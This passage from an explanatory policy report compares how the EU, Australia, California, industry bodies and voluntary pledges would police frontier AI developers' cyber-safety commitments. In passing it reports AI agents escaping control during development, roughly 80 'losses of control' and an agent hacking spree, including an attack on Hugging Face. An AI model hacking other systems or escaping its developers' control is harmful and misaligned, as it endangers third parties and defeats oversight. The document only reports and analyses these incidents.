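The Commission gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet.

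It is less clear whether the rules would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face. They apply to models on the European market, so they would probably cover GPT-5.6 Sol but perhaps not the unreleased research model behind most of the July activity.

### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate to regulate frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls during development and after release, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and respond to updated standards.

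The duty to maintain security during development covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

The government hasn't published a bill, a start date or a definition of a frontier company. It also hasn't decided whether a company's incident report could be used as evidence against it. A parliamentary committee had recommended limits on such use to encourage early reporting, but the government didn't mention them in its announcement. Companies that expect their first email about an incident to become evidence may delay it for several days while their lawyers work on the wording.

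### The companies' own regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which does not appear to have launched yet. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, and The Information reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026). No public account describes what it would require on cyber capabilities or how it could punish a company that ignored it.

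The authority is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he wanted an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release.

Brokers fund FINRA too, so the main difference is its legal backing. FINRA works because US law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join, and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA can also bar a broker from the business. A private AI authority would have none of this unless a government provided it. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

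Without a supervisor, the authority would depend on the companies it was judging. If its staff concluded that OpenAI had released a Critical model too early, OpenAI could threaten to leave and take its fees and reputation with it. Even a sincere founding company would have a reason to avoid rules that its next model might fail. Contracts that made it hard to leave would help, as would a board with a majority from outside the industry, but the companies have not said whether they plan either.

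### Safety rules and competition law

The founders named in reports do not include the other three members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft), xAI, Cohere or any Chinese developer. Some of these companies may be able to join later, but the founders will probably have written the first rules by then.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's head, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has since signed an international safety pledge with OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests he was not simply resisting common standards. He also has a commercial interest in the argument. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere's framework the lowest score of the twelve they examined, so demanding rules might cost it more than its larger rivals.

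American antitrust law generally allows competitors to write technical standards together, because buyers often benefit. The risk of liability is greater when companies must meet the standard to sell their products. In 1982, the Supreme Court held a society of engineers liable for a letter, issued in its name, suggesting that a manufacturer's boiler part was unsafe. A volunteer who worked for a rival manufacturer had helped issue the letter. An AI authority with employees of the three largest labs on its committees could face similar claims if it failed a smaller company's model.

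A shared method for running cyber ranges should cause little legal trouble. An agreement among the three companies to delay every model above a certain capability would be legally riskier, because competitors would be deciding together how much to supply. It might also do the most for safety, because companies would no longer worry that pausing would only make them fall behind. Government supervision would make such an agreement much easier to defend in court, so the failure of the federal plan weakened the authority's legal position as well as its independence.

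### Two pledges

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the one-page text commits companies to monitor models for cyber risks during training and deployment and to prevent them from hacking other systems. Each company promises to have an internal team that checks whether these controls work, an external auditor and a board committee.

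As written, this covers cyber incidents during development more directly than some of the companies' frameworks do. But President Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing", and the accord provides no penalty. Each company's auditor could report a failure to the board without the public ever hearing of it.

The Paris call for AI safety and security followed in November. BetaKit reports that Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands backed it, along with ten AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed. The call does not make clear how anyone would enforce it.

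Such pledges may have some indirect legal force. California's lawsuit claims that OpenAI's public assurances about testing were misleading, and a prosecutor could make the same claim about a promise in the accord that a company never meant to keep.

### If a developer broke its own cyber rule

Suppose a developer's tests show that a model has crossed the company's threshold for cyber capabilities. The company's framework requires filters and account monitoring before release, but the company releases the model before the monitoring is ready.

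| Route | Who could find out | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The attorney general, from the published summary, a whistleblower or a subpoena | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| California's unfair competition law | The attorney general; private plaintiffs who can show a loss | Ask a court to order changes; the state can also seek penalties |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The new office and the attorney general | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
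| EU AI Act | The AI Office, from the model report or its own tests | Fine up to 3% of turnover; order the model's withdrawal |
| Australia's plan | A new regulator and independent evaluators | "Significant penalties", still undefined |
| Standards Authority, if it launches | Perhaps its certified auditors | Not announced |
| White House accord | The company's own auditor and board | Press the company to act |
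| Paris call | Independent testers, where the company lets them in | Publish, if their contracts allow it |

Outsiders would need to show both that the model had passed the threshold and that a promised safeguard was missing. Researchers could discover a missing filter by sending the model forbidden requests, but they couldn't see whether anyone was monitoring accounts. Skilled hackers could show that the model was dangerous, but not necessarily that it had passed the company's threshold, which might depend on internal tests and on the company's own reading of a word such as "significant".

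A developer that reports honestly would largely reveal its own violations. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its results, and the Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on what OpenAI had disclosed. A developer that instead wrote that its model was below the threshold would risk a second violation, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about compliance. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which could cover many such claims if the threshold is vague.

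Contrary evidence is most likely to come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to regulators or their employer (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It doesn't protect contractors, although a developer may well use them to test its safeguards.

A prosecutor who suspects wrongdoing can demand documents. OpenAI told Bonta's office about its roughly 80 losses of control, but according to the complaint, the rest of its response to his subpoenas was mostly public information and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, even an attorney general may need many months to get information that a company's own engineers could find in an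 afternoon.

The penalties also differ greatly. California's $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of income for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53's main duties cover. The maximum EU fine would equal about eleven days of revenue for any larger company. A developer that expected to gain several weeks' sales by skipping a safeguard might accept the Californian penalty as a cost, especially if it was unlikely to be caught. The power to withdraw the model would be harder to ignore, and it is the only one of these remedies that would quickly protect people from a model already on sale.

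California may get a similar power. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes proposals that an expert panel gave Governor Gavin Newsom in November. State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Companies would have 48 hours to report incidents, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

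The panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they can keep working with them. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure, since a developer couldn't choose a more agreeable firm. OpenAI has supported Californian bills on independent assessments and on standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. To detect and report the violation in this example, an assigned auditor would need the right to read the internal cyber results before release and to tell the state about them without the developer's permission.
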